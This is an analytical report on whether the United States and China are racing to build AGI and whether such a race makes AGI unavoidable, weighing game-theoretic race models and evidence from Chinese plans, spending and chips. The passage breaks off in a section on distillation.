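# Is the US–China AI race real, and does it make AGI unstoppable?

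## The argument that a race makes AGI unstoppable

The United States and China have the world's two strongest artificial intelligence (AI) industries, and American politicians and executives often describe the two countries as racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some of them argue that neither country can stop while the other continues, so AGI is inevitable and the only open question is who gets it first. This argument depends on two separate claims, that the countries are in such a race and that a race would make AGI unavoidable, and the first could be true even if the second is false.

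AGI here means AI that matches or outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every domain. Not all writers on the race use the terms this way. The *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China, describes AGI that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke, who think the race story is misleading, write in The Wire China that AGI commonly refers to AI that can at least match humans on most cognitive tasks, "thereby creating crucial strategic advantages" for whoever reaches it first. That definition assumes that the first owner would gain an advantage, which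 is disputed.

### Two things called a race

"Race" can loosely mean ordinary competition, in which companies and governments compete for chips, customers and the best model, and nobody expects the competition to end. In the strict sense, a race to AGI ends when one side builds it, and each side tries to be first because it expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage that leaves second place worth little.

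The ordinary competition is fierce. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. The models are cheap, users can customise them, and they perform nearly as well as frontier models (the most capable at a given time). The United States has no open-weight alternative that competes at the price. The committee also believes the releases are part of a deliberate, state-funded effort to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI.

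All of that could be true of a government with no interest in AGI. A state that wanted export revenue, influence abroad and cheap automation at home would also subsidise models, give them away and undercut American prices. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes roughly this argument, saying that constraints on the industry and Beijing's own priorities have Chinese developers "racing along other axes of progress". So evidence of hard competition over models and markets is not yet evidence of a race to AGI, though people regularly cite it as if it were.

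The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. A government can end a race among its own companies by passing a law. The argument that AGI is unstoppable therefore depends on China, which American law cannot reach.

### The four claims

People who argue this way seldom set the argument out in full. Assembled from what they say, it comes to this:

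1. China is trying to build AGI, or would go on if the United States stopped.
2. Whoever builds AGI first gains a decisive and lasting advantage.
3. So neither side can afford to stop alone.
4. The two sides cannot reach an agreement to stop together and verify it.

If neither side will stop alone and they cannot stop together, nobody stops, and AGI gets built. (The argument assumes that AGI is technically within reach.) The conclusion depends on all four claims.

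If claim 1 is false, the United States could stop without handing AGI to anyone, and its losses would be commercial. This holds however hard Chinese firms compete for customers in the meantime. The stronger version of the claim is that Beijing is trying to build AGI now. The weaker version is that Chinese developers would continue towards AGI if the American ones stopped, whatever Beijing wants today. The argument needs only the weaker version, so evidence about China's current plans cannot quite settle the matter. Continuing with other AI work, such as improving factory software, would not be enough, because it would not threaten anyone with defeat.

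If claim 2 is false, a country that pauses loses sales and prestige but can hope to catch up later. The usual argument for the claim is that AI that is good at AI research speeds up work on its own successor, so a lead of a few months widens until the leader has military or economic means that its rival cannot match. But the speed-up might be modest, the follower might copy or steal the results, and a technical lead might not give the leader power over a state with nuclear weapons. It also matters whether the advantage lasts, because one that disappears after a year is a much weaker reason to take risks. The Commission's demanding definition of AGI makes claim 2 easier to believe but claim 1 harder to show, because it is no longer enough to show that China wants very good AI.

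Claim 3 follows from the first two only with the added assumption that each government fears the other's AGI more than it fears AGI itself. A government that expected any AGI to escape its builders' control would gain nothing by building it first, and could stop out of self-interest even if the other continued. *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, includes this balance of fears as a variable.

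Claim 3 describes what game theory calls a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Two countries can each be unable to stop alone and still both prefer to stop together, and states that go on to sign arms control treaties often start from that position. Only claim 4 rules out stopping together. It could be true because the governments never agree on terms, or because they agree but lack verification, a way for each to check that the other is keeping its word. Without verification, a secret data centre would be enough to undo the treaty.

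### Who argues this way

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy its proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) wrote that America's AI sector was approaching AGI and that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It said the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", and cited R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence.

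OpenAI wrote in the letter that if Chinese developers can train on any data they like while American companies lose the fair use defence in copyright law, "the race for AI is effectively over. America loses". It cited the same rivalry to support its other requests, including relief from state AI laws (it counted 781 proposed bills that year) and federal help with data centres and power lines.

The letter opens with AGI but mostly describes an ordinary contest. OpenAI rated R1 "at best on par with several US models", worried that China would push its systems on countries that need infrastructure money, and wanted as much of the world as possible to build on American AI, which it called "winning diffusion". Of the four claims, OpenAI asserted a version of claim 1 about leadership by 2030, left claim 2 mostly implicit, and did not discuss an agreement with Beijing.

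The Commission was more explicit about the goal. In November 2024, the top recommendation of its 32 was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, modelled on the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. It also recommended that Congress give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority and money for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX Rating", which puts an order at the front of the queue. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

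The recommendation contains no evidence of a Chinese AGI programme. Commissioners made that part of the case in interviews. One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power" (story carried by ThePrint). The second remark is weaker than claim 2, because a shift in the balance of power need not be decisive or lasting. Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to be the first mover.

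A year after the report, the White House also invoked the Manhattan Project, but for a large programme of AI for science, which is quite different from what the Commission had asked for. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which aims to double American scientific productivity in ten years using AI. According to CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*, the administration presents it as this generation's Manhattan Project, intended to speed up discovery, strengthen national security and secure technological leadership over China. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) pointed out that the order committed no money, though a budget law from that July had already provided $150 million for steps towards self-improving AI models for science, mostly for cleaning up scientific data. By July 2026, more than 15 agencies were to contribute, according to the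 White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

The Commission has meanwhile given much of its attention to other parts of the competition. The technology chapters of the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) are about China's use of data and its bid to control AI production from chips to models. In August 2026 Kuiken, by then vice chair, called a national data strategy the Commission's most important recommendation, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an account of a Reuters story by the Shanghai news site 观察者网.

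Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave perhaps the fullest statement of the inevitability argument, though he has since revised part of it. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, because the technology is so valuable to economies and armies and because nothing could enforce a halt. This argument includes claim 1 in its conditional form, claim 3 and claim 4. China was the obvious candidate to continue, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted Amodei describing it as "second only to the United States in AI capabilities".

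Amodei gave another reason, unrelated to racing: the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. This bears on claim 4, since a simple recipe means more parties to monitor under any agreement. By September, Amodei was proposing a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The third of its three steps was coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. In December, he supported a pause only if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China, and he warned against an American delay alone, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). He therefore still held claim 3, but he had come to treat claim 4 as a problem that governments should try to solve.

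The shortest statement of claim 2 comes from President Trump, who told reporters in September 2026 that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (ABC News, 2026) reported that he also did not want to cede America's edge to China, which is claim 3.

### Replies, and the evidence that bears on each claim

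Critics have three main replies. The first is that China is not racing to build AGI. Ó héigeartaigh and Loke see a government focused on spreading AI through the economy, with no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI. The second is that talk of a race helps to create one. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, made a related point about inevitability when she told the Carnegie Council that people build AI by choice and always have "the option of not building it". The third is that rivals can end a race by agreement, and Ferguson calls for a new détente based on AI arms control.

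These disputes call for different kinds of evidence. The evidence for claim 1 is the goals stated by Chinese leaders and in official plans, how much the state and the companies spend, and what the leading Chinese developers say they are building. The conditional version also depends on whether those developers could keep advancing without American work to follow. The House committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, an American halt would slow China as well, though nobody has had a chance to measure by how much.

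Claim 2 is the hardest to test, because no country has yet held the kind of lead it describes. Comparison with the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted four years, helps a little. Measurements of how quickly followers catch up with frontier models and of how much AI speeds up AI research also help a little. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* offers a framework for analyzing how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI develops.

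Mathematical models can show which combinations of fears and rewards would make it irrational for a country to stop alone, as claim 3 says, but they can't show whether the governments in Washington and Beijing actually have those fears. The evidence on claim 4 comes from the record of past arms control, technical work on how one country could check another's chips and data centres, and, since September 2026, how governments and companies responded when the heads of leading AI companies asked for a slowdown.

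## What mathematical models of an AI race show

Game theory can test whether rivals in a race really have no reason to stop unless the others do. Much of this work on AI builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a short paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2013, published in a journal in 2016). The paper models how much safety competing developers would give up to finish first, and its model is simple enough to work through by hand.

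### The model step by step

In the model, n teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, in which case every team gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad a rival's success is for a team. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

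The value of µ, the maximum skill, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping every precaution. That outweighs any difference in skill if µ is 0.2, but hardly matters if µ is 10.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of safety levels at which no team would gain by changing only its own. Teams could reach it gradually, each reducing its precautions a little because the others have reduced theirs.

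Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/µ. But its AI is now slightly more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

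se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

This holds when µ is below en. Above that, no team gains by cutting corners, so every team chooses s = 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

When information is private, each team knows only its own capability x. It chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the least capable teams take the most risk.

With public information, everyone knows everything, and the leader's choice of safety depends on its margin ∆ over the second team. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can stay behind and expect a payoff of s(1 − e), or overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − ∆, which is then roughly its expected payoff. The two payoffs are equal when s = ∆/e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake (again up to 1).

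Putting numbers into the formulas gives these risks of disaster:

| Teams (n) | Importance of skill (µ) | Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The top row shows how knowing more can raise the risk. Two teams that know nothing each choose a safety level of 0.5. With private information, a team chooses half its own capability, so the strongest possible team still chooses 0.5 and every weaker team chooses less. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third and the risk is 67%. With public information, the leader's safety equals its margin over the other team, which also averages one third. Safety falls because a team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival just behind it, has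 a much better idea of whether taking less care would change who wins.

Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every column, because losing to a rival hurts less. Doubling µ also lowers it, because recklessness buys less. Private information is then safer than public, since the winner gambles only if it is weak, which means that every team is weak, while with public information two strong teams gamble whenever they are close. Adding three teams raises the risk. Each team now wins only one time in five, so it seldom bears the cost of its own corner-cutting. (With private information and a high µ, extra teams can make the race safer, because the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak.)

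Armstrong and colleagues concluded that building trust, sharing technology and merging projects would help, and that teams might also agree to move away from the equilibrium.

### A race that nobody may leave

The model assumes that every team races to build the AI, so its results don't show that a race must happen or that one must end in AGI. Teams can choose how careful to be, but they can't choose to stay out, and the model assigns no value to a world in which nobody builds the AI.

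The same is true of later work that sounds closer to the US–China question. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. It assumes that AGI "is guaranteed to be developed by exactly one country", so it can't be used as evidence that AGI is inevitable. Its main result is that countries tend to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of going fast, and that cooperation, which here means both countries building AGI at the slower speed, becomes more stable when the risk is larger.

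Letting a team leave the race greatly changes the outcome of the 2013 model, though Armstrong and colleagues did not consider this extension. Take two teams with no information, µ = 0.2 and e = 0.5. If both race, each chooses s = 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. Winning is then worth an expected 0.2 and losing 0.1. Each team wins half the time, so racing is worth 0.15 to it. Now suppose one team leaves and the other sees it leave. The remaining team has no rival, so it chooses s = 1 and succeeds. The team that left gets 1 − e = 0.5, more than three times what it could expect from racing.

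At e = 1, leaving yields 0 and racing yields 0.05, so the team instead stays in and accepts a 90% chance of disaster. With µ still at 0.2, racing becomes the better choice at an enmity of about 0.94. Below that (unless enmity is so low that both teams would be careful anyway), a team does better by letting its rival win safely. Whether it is rational to stop alone therefore depends on how bad a team thinks its rival's victory would be. A government can use the formulas to work out which of its beliefs matter, and by how much, but it takes evidence about Washington and Beijing themselves to establish whether either sees the other's success as half as bad as catastrophe or fully as bad.

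The extension has two weaknesses. First, the remaining team is fully careful only if it trusts that the other has left. A team that pretended to leave could set its safety at 0.8, be certain to beat its unsuspecting rival, and get a payoff of 0.8. Leaving therefore has to be verifiable, which raises the last of the four claims again. Second, even if one team does leave, the other still builds the AI, so dropping out ends the race but doesn't prevent AGI.

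### Luck, and the chance to respond

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts objected in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* that the teams in the 2013 model never adapt to one another over time, and that nobody rewards or punishes them for their conduct. Other researchers have since relaxed several of the model's assumptions, and its result about information has proved the least robust.

In the original model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its "decisiveness" parameter, m, sets how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 in the final score wins about 65% of the time, and at m = 1 it wins barely more than half the time. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the same as the original. Lower decisiveness generally means lower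 risk, because there is less to gain from giving up safety for a small lead. In the case the paper plots, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. Complete ignorance is still never more dangerous than private information.

They illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, while they had 40. This is a good example of a race driven by bad information, but it is more relevant to the speed of a build-up than to safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked their cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't confirm it.

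A lead can make a race more dangerous, even though it gives the leader time to be careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that can wait until they understand a technology better before they use it. A laggard holds back if it is far behind or not very hostile. But a hostile laggard that is fairly close will cut corners to gamble on overtaking, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up. So if America builds up a lead to give itself time for safety, as many people recommend, it might frighten China into taking the risks that America hoped to avoid. In the model, making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can also fail to reduce the overall risk, because states that had avoided the most dangerous version may start using it.

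The most relevant formal work of 2026 is *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full pause to a sprint. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the leading AI is ahead of that knowledge. The firms care only about profit, which a disaster would end.

The analysis covers only equilibria in which firms respond just to the current state of play. If the danger is low, the only such equilibrium found is racing. If the danger is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leading firm voluntarily pauses when it gets too far ahead of safety. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing are both possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

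Fudenberg and Koh's formulas also show when both firms do better by pacing themselves, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. Suppose two evenly matched firms could raise their profits by 20% a year by racing, and safety advances at half of racing speed. Pacing is then better for both than racing forever if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to at least about 10% a year. That is a very high risk, though Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about harm to everyone else would tolerate less risk. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

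In this model hidden capabilities make restraint harder, which is close to the opposite of the 2013 result. The results differ because teams in the older model choose only once, so what they learn about a rival can only change how much risk they take. Firms in this model choose repeatedly, so they can respond if a rival sprints, and expecting that response gives each firm a reason not to sprint. But a firm that can hide its progress builds a lead before anyone responds. Governments can revise their AI policies every year, so the repeated model seems the better guide to their behaviour, and in that model transparency makes restraint easier.

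People may not behave as the equilibria predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. A safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half, but unsafe moves increased the risk of losing out at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

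The predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than people facing 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a further analysis not planned in advance, they found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker, because the effect was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would hit both sides.

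### When disaster is worse than defeat

Armstrong and colleagues capped enmity at 1, so teams in their model never prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. At that cap, a team considers the two equally bad and will take almost any risk to win. Several later writers think this misjudges how states would view losing control of a superintelligence.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, a rival has a strong reason to steal the technology or attack the project before it is finished. A system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm its owner if control failed. If control held, the few people in charge of the system would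 have the same advantage over their own country, which would threaten the democracy the race was meant to defend. If superintelligence instead arrived gradually, rivals could keep up, and there would be no decisive advantage to race for.

In one model, the AI race is a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium. In a trust dilemma, each side does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. In the model's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

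The numbers are only illustrations, though, and the conclusion depends on them. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would hold back only if it thought the other state was more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth more than 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a state that would build superintelligence because it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. Their argument works well against people who hold both racing assumptions and take loss of control seriously, but a government that thinks control will be easy and a pre-emptive attack unlikely can consistently reject it.

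Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put a number on how bad a disaster has to be. Two states each choose to race, with a 15% risk of disaster if they win, or to "pause". A safe victory is worth 1, and a disaster costs C, which can be larger than 1. For two evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all prize and moderate uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give two thresholds:

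- If C is below about 0.76, both states race.
- Between 0.76 and about 2.16, each state pauses if it expects the other to, and races if it doesn't.
- Above 2.16, each state pauses even if the other races.

If the winner's advantage shrinks from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.23 and 1.22. So a government will stop alone if it thinks a disaster would be bad enough for itself, even if it doesn't value the survival of humanity above its own interests. When the two sides are unequal, the leader can prefer to pause while the laggard prefers to race.

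"Moratorium" is too strong a word for the pause that Roussel and colleagues model, because a state that pauses still develops superintelligence, with full precautions, and one side still wins. They usefully show when self-interest favours a careful race over a reckless one, but they don't model a world where nobody builds superintelligence. They also argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the new government safety institutes. This is fair evidence of public alarm, but weaker evidence of what the two governments would risk.

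RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly found that adding cumulative existential risks to the model could create the conditions for cooperation.

### Stopping a rival by force

A state that can't trust its rival to hold back might still be able to stop it from finishing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state rushes to build superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, first with spies and hidden cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps with missiles. Large data centres are hard to hide and harder to defend, and burying one could make construction take three to five times as long. Since each side knows this,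 neither should expect its own attempt to succeed.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not support a voluntary moratorium, because they think states could not verify it and would therefore break it. But they think deterrence may produce "a stalemate that postpones the emergence of superintelligence". So people can believe that the rivalry is real, that winning would be decisive and that the rivals cannot trust each other, and still deny that the race will continue until someone builds superintelligence.

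The case for deterrence is made in prose and diagrams, without a solved model, and it has serious gaps. Katzke and Futerman treat the same threat of attack as a reason to fear war, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Deterrence also requires each side to see what the other is building and to recognise when it becomes intolerable. Nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger, but an AI project could approach superintelligence through a series of upgrades that each look like ordinary commercial progress, none of which would obviously justify an attack on its own.

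## What China's plans, spending and companies show

A government racing to AGI would show public signs of it, even if it kept the details secret. Its leaders would name AGI as a goal, probably with a date. The central government would fund a few large projects and give them first claim on the country's best chips, and officials would treat delay as dangerous.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that China is pursuing a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own semiconductors (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D.*). Huawei coordinates a network of chip factories and equipment makers, the government supports work on everything from etching to lithography, and the current Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American restrictions. Chan does not think Chinese policymakers are pursuing AGI. In his account, they want AI as a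 general-purpose technology that will improve many industries. The chip programme shows how Beijing behaves when it thinks it has to catch up quickly, though better chips would also help China build AGI.

### Two readings of Beijing's plans

In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target, and might not even want it. Most influential Chinese policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and thought current methods were a promising step but probably not enough. When Chinese models caught up with Western ones in 2024, the government responded by pushing even harder for AI adoption across the economy and government.

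The same year, the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* reached the opposite conclusion. The foundation, a Washington research institute, sees adoption and frontier research as two halves of one strategy. Adoption brings in money and political support, while research gives China control of the technology and opens a path to AGI.

Jamestown is right that a government can want both AGI and factory software, so enthusiasm for factory software doesn't prove indifference to AGI. But if adoption policies also count as evidence of a push for AGI, it's hard to say what a government without such a push would do differently. The goals in the official plans are a better test.

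The State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017. Jamestown points to one of its research topics, "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". *China's Advanced AI Research*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, described work at some 30 organisations in fields the plan names, including brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. It found that China sees this research as moving towards general AI. Chan reads the same plan as an effort to put AI into manufacturing, health care and other sectors. Both descriptions can be accurate, because large states normally fund long lists of research topics, and doing so commits them to very little.

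In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that China had to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. He called for advances in basic theory and for chips and software under Chinese control. Jamestown treats this as a "tacit endorsement" of AGI as an attainable goal, but none of the remarks it quotes mentions AGI. The choice of Professor Zheng Nanning to brief the meeting is slightly better evidence of such an endorsement. According to Zilan Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), Zheng has his own theory of AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world.

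The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025, has the clearest targets. It calls for the penetration rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described the 2030 target as integrating AI across 90% of the economy, which is a much bigger claim. The targets measure how widely a class of products is used, not how much economic output depends on AI or how capable the AI is. The text doesn't specify whether the percentages refer to people, firms or devices. China could meet both percentages with smart devices and office assistants running on models that already exist.

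Jamestown nevertheless concludes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". This stretches the term AGI to cover almost any useful AI agent. Under this report's definition, the initiative sets no AGI target.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, is harder for the sceptics to explain. It mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan. It calls for China to "explore pathways toward the development of" 通用人工智能, which many readers translate as AGI. The sentence contains no date, budget or measure of success. The government's 2026 work report, which covers the year's immediate priorities, doesn't mention AGI. In the same forum, the writer Johanna Costigan inferred that Beijing considers the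 idea worth researching over several years, but not urgent.

### A disputed word, and a lot of local programmes

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "general-purpose AI". An ordinary chatbot that can write letters and debug code is general-purpose, though it doesn't match humans at most cognitive tasks. Specialists still disagree on the translation. In DigiChina's forum, Costigan translated the term as "general-purpose AI", while Paul Triolo of the Asia Society translated it as "AGI".

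Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks that readers could safely take 通用人工智能 to mean "general-purpose AI" in 2017 but not in 2026. The new plan has a sentence about exploring 通用人工智能, followed by one about 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models). If the two terms meant the same thing, the planners would have had little reason to list them separately.

This is a good argument that AGI has entered the plan, but it also weakens some of Jamestown's evidence. In June 2025 China's industry ministry told its units to coordinate general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific ones, and Jamestown took this as a sign that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. If Qian is right to separate general-purpose large models from AGI, the instruction was about the kind of model that many companies already sell.

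Even people who clearly mean AGI may picture it differently from Silicon Valley. Many of the Chinese scientists Qian quotes think that human-level intelligence requires a body. They imagine AI that acts in the physical world and learns from the results. Funding this means paying for robots, sensors and data collection, which the Chinese government might want anyway because the country's workforce is shrinking.

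Much of Jamestown's remaining evidence comes from cities and provinces:

- The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities.
- In 2023 the city of Beijing published measures that included shared computing power, open training data and "exploring new paths toward AGI".
- Shanghai announced a programme in April 2025 covering five kinds of AI, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.
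- Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions in 2023, and some winners in Anhui could get provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars.

CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* adds another city, where developers hope that data from the whole of human activity will help AGI emerge.

So parts of the Chinese state are paying for work whose leaders call it AGI research. Two national ministries also back the institute in Beijing, so it isn't purely a local project. But local programmes are a poor guide to what the central government wants, because local governments compete for investment and to meet targets, and they can overdo it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that local governments had raced to build data centres, often without regard for demand, and that central planners were now trying to stop the waste. Qian also describes state-backed laboratories interpreting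 the AI+ Initiative creatively to justify AGI research they already wanted to do. In that case the ideas come from the scientists, and the leadership has so far adopted only a cautious version of them.

### Money, chips and the gap

China's AI spending doesn't look like a sprint. Alibaba, one of the country's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Chan puts the combined 2026 plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. That averages more than $160 billion per company, about nine times Alibaba's annual rate.

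Company budgets leave out substantial state support. Energy subsidies have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres that use Chinese chips, according to Charles Sun of Yale in DigiChina's forum. China also has a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, with robotics among its main targets. Even if all of it went into data centres, it would equal only about a fifth of what the four American companies plan to spend this year.

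Beijing is pooling computing power mainly to waste less of it. Schaefer explains that a national network will send work to underused data centres. This would help thousands of businesses run AI more cheaply, but it is different from putting the best chips in one place to train one enormous model. The Five-Year Plan's proposal to explore "ultra-large" computing clusters is worth watching because it is closer to what an AGI project would need.

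Chinese models are nevertheless close behind. In April 2026 Chan estimated the lag at "several months or more", and in September VandeHei put it at about half a year, citing CSIS. VandeHei cautioned that nobody has a reliable way to measure the gap and that every new model changes the estimates. A six-month gap is small enough to worry Americans who think a short lead could be decisive. But it doesn't show that China is trying to reach AGI first, since a company that only wanted to sell good, cheap models would also try to stay close.

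Chan thinks China is running its own races in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Chinese developers give away many of their best models, get more out of each chip and build AI into phones, cars and robots. But they might do all this even if they badly wanted AGI, because they can't get enough computing power to compete the way American developers do.

American-led export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Its factories have to use older machines and repeat steps, so more chips fail and each working chip costs more. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but domestic firms supplied 41% in 2025. Chan still expects individual Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's. Qian suggests that the shortage may even make Chinese scientists more inclined to believe that AGI depends on robots and physical data, since China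 has many factories and too few chips.

Brookings reported that when the US relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, China restricted imports to protect its own chip industry. If the Chinese government had expected AGI within two or three years, and expected the winner to dominate, it would have bought every chip it could. If it were preparing for a long contest, it might well accept a delay to avoid depending on its rival. The decision is good evidence that China does not see the race as urgent, but weaker evidence that it lacks ambition in AI.

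### How much comes from copying

Chinese companies may also be keeping up through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026) that three US security agencies had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Beijing called American accusations of AI theft "groundless", according to The Straits Times (2026).

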